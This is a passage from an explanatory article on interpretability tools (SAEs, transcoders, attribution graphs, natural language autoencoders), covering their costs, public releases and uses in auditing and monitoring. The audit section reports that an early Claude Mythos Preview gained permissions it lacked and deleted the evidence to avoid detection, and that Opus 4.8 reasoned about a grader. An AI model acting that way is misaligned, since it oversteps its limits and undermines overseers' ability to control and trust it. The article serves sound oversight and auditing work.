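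Most of the transcoder's weights are in its decoders. A feature at the first layer needs a separate decoder direction for each of the 16 layers it can write to, a feature at the second layer needs 15, and so on. This gives 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 tables of decoder directions, each with 65,536 × 2,048 numbers. With the encoders, the transcoder has about 20 billion weights, though it imitates only part of a model that has about 1 billion. Chanin's SAE has about 150 million weights.

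Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 for their transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which means about 80% of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt through features. Anthropic's transcoder scored 0.61 on the "telephone" prompt, but the models and prompts were different, so the two scores don't show which transcoder is better. Storage is another obstacle, since the activations for the Llama run would have filled about 20 terabytes. The team compressed them to about 4, partly by storing each number less precisely.

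The number of decoder tables in a cross-layer transcoder grows roughly with the square of the number of layers in the model. Google reduced the training needed for *Gemma Scope 2* by starting from transcoders it had already trained on single layers, but it still released cross-layer versions only for models of up to 1 billion parameters. Few academic groups could repeat the whole release, which according to Google required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters.

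For the NLA on Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100s each. This took 576 GPU-hours, not counting the warm start, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The NLA used the most compute of the three tools, but its target model was also more than 20 times the size of Llama-3.2-1B. Per billion parameters, the NLA took about 21 GPU-hours and the cross-layer transcoder more than 100. Two such different runs are not enough to establish how either tool's compute would grow with model size, but they are a reason to doubt that an NLA always takes the most compute to train.

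An NLA covers only one layer, so a researcher who picks the wrong layer has to pay to train another NLA. This could easily have happened in the reward-bias game. But an NLA trained on one version of a model seems to transfer well to its fine-tuned versions, so a developer doesn't need a new one for every checkpoint.

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) offers a cheaper way to get written descriptions by training only a small adapter. Training takes 4 to 6 hours on one A100 for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Claude wrote about 840,000 topic descriptions for one training set, at a cost of roughly $300. The adapter learns from labeled vectors, so it can reproduce mistakes in the labels.

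### What a reading costs

To read one token's activation, Chanin's SAE multiplies it by a table of 2,304 × 32,768 numbers, which takes about 75 million multiplications. Gemma-2-2B does more than 2 billion to process that token, so the SAE adds less than 4% to the number of multiplications.

An NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, and each of them requires a full pass through a verbalizer the size of the target model. For every token of a 10,000-token transcript, the bill is

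10,000 activations × 500 tokens = 5,000,000 generated tokens

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* reports a speed of 1,521 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model and assumes that speed falls in proportion to size. On that assumption, a 27-billion-parameter verbalizer would write about 450 tokens per second and need about three hours on one A100 to produce the explanations. Well-tuned software would be faster. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the explanations would cost $50, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read them. The SAE could process the same activations in well under a second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA over every token of a transcript much longer than this.

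Auditors therefore explain only a sample of positions. The same verbalizer could write fifty explanations, about 25,000 tokens, in under a minute, but auditors would miss anything that appears only at the other 9,950 positions. Averaging activations over stretches of text also reduces the number of explanations needed, but it may dilute brief signals.

Attribution graphs are too slow to cover a whole transcript. At a minute or two each, 10,000 graphs would take one to two weeks. A researcher usually wants a graph for one puzzling word, so most of the time goes into interpreting it. Less common graphs can take longer to compute. Shabalin and Piotrowski used about 3 H200-hours for one that traced a steering vector instead of a word.

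SAE features also need labels, but each feature only has to be labelled once. Chanin spent about $30 on API calls in tests that labelled and scored 1,000 features 20 times. At that rate, labelling and scoring all 32,768 features once would cost about $50. Reading the results is harder. If 100 features are active at each token, a 10,000-token transcript produces a million labels, many of them repeated, and someone has to decide which ones matter.

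### What is already public

Most researchers don't have to train anything, because developers have released tools for many open models.

| Resource | What it offers | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope 2* | SAEs and per-layer transcoders for every layer | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters |
| Neuronpedia feature pages | SAE features to browse | Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3, gpt-oss, Llama 3.3 70B and others |
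| circuit-tracer library | Code for computing graphs and testing them | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 up to 14B, gpt-oss 20B, Gemma 3 up to 27B |
| Neuronpedia graph builder | Graphs in a web browser | Gemma 2 2B at launch, with small Qwen3 models added later |
| Released NLAs | Weights for the verbalizer and reconstructor | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Neuronpedia NLA demo | Explanations in a web browser or through an API | Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B |

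*Gemma Scope 2* covers both the base and chat versions of each model, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced the graph library and the browser version, with worked examples on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The library's page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists cross-layer transcoders only for those two models and gpt-oss 20B. Users of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have only per-layer transcoders.

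Gemma 3 12B and 27B are the only models in the table that have all three tools. A researcher could read one activation of the 27B model with an SAE and an NLA, then build a graph for the word that followed. Public tools are also starting to cover attention, which graphs with frozen attention leave unexplained. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs, developed by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, that include nodes for attention. Anyone can now generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

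### An auditor before release

An auditor at the company that built the model can run all three tools on the model itself and search its training data. Anthropic's system cards, and papers on the same audits, record the following uses.

| Model | Tool | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SAE features | Screening training transcripts for signs of deception, distress and awareness of tests |
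| Claude Opus 4.6 | Attribution graphs | Tracing the misreported tool result and the answer Claude kept writing by mistake |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Written explanations | Investigating replies in the wrong language and the misreported tool result |
| Claude Mythos Preview | NLA | Interpreting a false claim about macros and the removal of evidence after an exploit |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | NLA | Finding training transcripts in which Claude seemed to reason about a grader |

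Bazzani and Mossing describe the last two audits. An early version of Mythos Preview devised a way to gain permissions it didn't have, then deleted the evidence. The explanations described the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection, and parts of the exploit as deliberately made to look harmless. In the Opus 4.8 cases, neither the prompt nor Claude's output mentioned grading.

The deleted evidence would have looked suspicious to anyone who read the transcript. The Opus 4.8 cases show the value of NLAs more clearly because the text contained no such clue, although that also makes the explanations harder to check.

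An auditor can read natural language explanations without help, and can ask colleagues who built the tools about features and graphs. The most likely mistake is to stop at the first account that fits, particularly when a release date is near. Among thousands of explanations, an auditor can nearly always find one that supports what they already suspect. An easy check is to read explanations of similar transcripts in which the model behaved normally, because phrases that also appear there don't explain the behaviour.

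### An academic with open weights

A university researcher can do useful interpretability work with one rented GPU. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) reports running Gemma 3 27B on a single H100 and Llama 3.3 70B on a single H200, both from a cloud service. It also used the released Gemma NLA to check 500 trials for mentions of a concept. An NLA user has to load the verbalizer, which kitft's *NLA Models* lists at 27 billion parameters for Gemma and 71 billion for Llama. Editing explanations and steering with the result also requires the reconstructor, which adds 19 billion or 47 billion parameters, respectively.

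A small SAE is inexpensive to train, and a cross-layer transcoder for a 1-billion-parameter model can be trained on a university cluster. An academic new to the field can read NLA explanations and feature labels straight away but will need practice to read attribution graphs. Neuronpedia points beginners to a two-part video course, *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, taught by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire.

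Small SAEs take little compute to train, so researchers can train several variants, but choosing the one with the best benchmark score can easily go wrong. Chanin ran the same tests on the same SAE with different random seeds and got different scores. On a probing test that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, two SAEs must differ by at least 0.008 in accuracy for a single comparison to mean much. On one version of a test that measures how well deleting features removes a bias from a classifier, the threshold is 0.086, and scores on that version fell as the SAEs received more training.

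Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs from three random starts each. On several common tests, a different design scored best with each start. An academic who trains each design once is therefore likely to mistake noise for an improvement. Each run takes 3 GPU-hours, so repeating the training is affordable and probably a better use of the money than trying another design.

### An engineer monitoring traffic

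Monitoring a deployed model requires a tool that can process every conversation as it happens. If a service handles a million 1,000-token conversations a day, running a 27-billion-parameter verbalizer on every token would occupy about 13,000 A100s around the clock, at the speed estimated above. An SAE or a linear probe would add only a small percentage to the compute needed to run the model, which is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that those methods might scale where NLAs can't. Google DeepMind already uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini.

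The engineer could still use an NLA as a second stage. If a probe flags 1% of conversations and the NLA explains 50 tokens in each, the verbalizer must generate 250 million tokens a day, which would take six or seven A100s. Attribution graphs have no obvious use in this system, except to explain why the model gave one particular reply.

The engineer mostly sees a score and a threshold, which take no interpretability training to read. But a feature's label is not a reliable guide to what the detector will catch. A feature labelled for living rooms was inactive on the French phrase, and absorption can leave a feature inactive in cases its label seems to cover. The engineer should measure misses and false alarms on labelled traffic, including other languages and known jailbreaks. Anyone with that much labelled traffic can also train a probe, which usually works better than the feature.

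Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of the million conversations are harmful and the probe flags all of them, 9,900 of its 10,000 flags are false. An NLA explanation can help a reviewer sort the flags faster, but it shouldn't be the sole reason for suspending an account, since it may describe something the user never wrote.

### A journalist or policy reader handed a finding

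A journalist can't reproduce a result on Claude, even with a paid account, but can try the tools on other models through public demos. Neuronpedia lets a visitor chat with Gemma or Llama, change a word in the model's reply, and read the explanation at that token again. The site warns that explanations can contain invented details, and a visitor should find some within half an hour.

Newcomers can read only the written explanations without help, which also makes these the easiest of the three outputs to misuse. An attribution graph looks like something that needs an expert, but a sentence such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" looks like a quotation from Claude. The most likely mistake is to report it as one, even though the verbalizer generated the sentence and Claude's own response contained nothing like it.

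Percentages are also easy to misread. Anthropic reported that, according to NLA explanations, Claude recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark. A headline writer will probably leave out the explanations and write that Claude knew it was being tested. The figure counts any transcript in which at least one of 50 explanations referred to a test, so explaining 100 tokens per transcript instead of 50 could have raised it without any change in Claude. It is safer to quote it alongside the figure for ordinary conversations, which was under 1%.

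Before repeating a finding, a journalist or policy adviser can ask how many transcripts the researchers examined, how they chose the one they published, and whether an intervention changed the model's behaviour. These questions don't require access to the weights, and a company that has done the work should be able to answer them quickly.

### AI agents as readers

Nobody will spend 250 hours on one transcript, so other language models do much of the reading, as they did with the flagged transcripts in the Opus 4.6 audit. NLA output suits this especially well because agents can search, group and summarise it like any other text. A journalist, or an auditor without interpretability training, may therefore see only an agent's summary.

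Handing the output to an agent doesn't remove the need for skill, because agents in controlled tests have often failed to benefit from the tools they were given. An agent's summary can also omit important details, such as whether the explanations "mention deception" at one token or forty, and whether they do so before or after the model acted. In the calculator case, that timing was part of the evidence that Claude had not planned to deceive. An agent's report should therefore give the position of each explanation it relies on, how many explanations the agent read, and how many supported the claim.

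Agents may also share the verbalizer's biases. At Anthropic, one Claude model may write the warm-start descriptions, a copy of another becomes the verbalizer, and a third reads and grades the explanations. If all three tend to find the same kinds of explanation plausible, the third is unlikely to catch the verbalizer's mistakes. Using a reader from another company would help, though Gemini's poor predictions with NLA explanations in the CHIVE test suggest that an unfamiliar reader can also be misled more easily.
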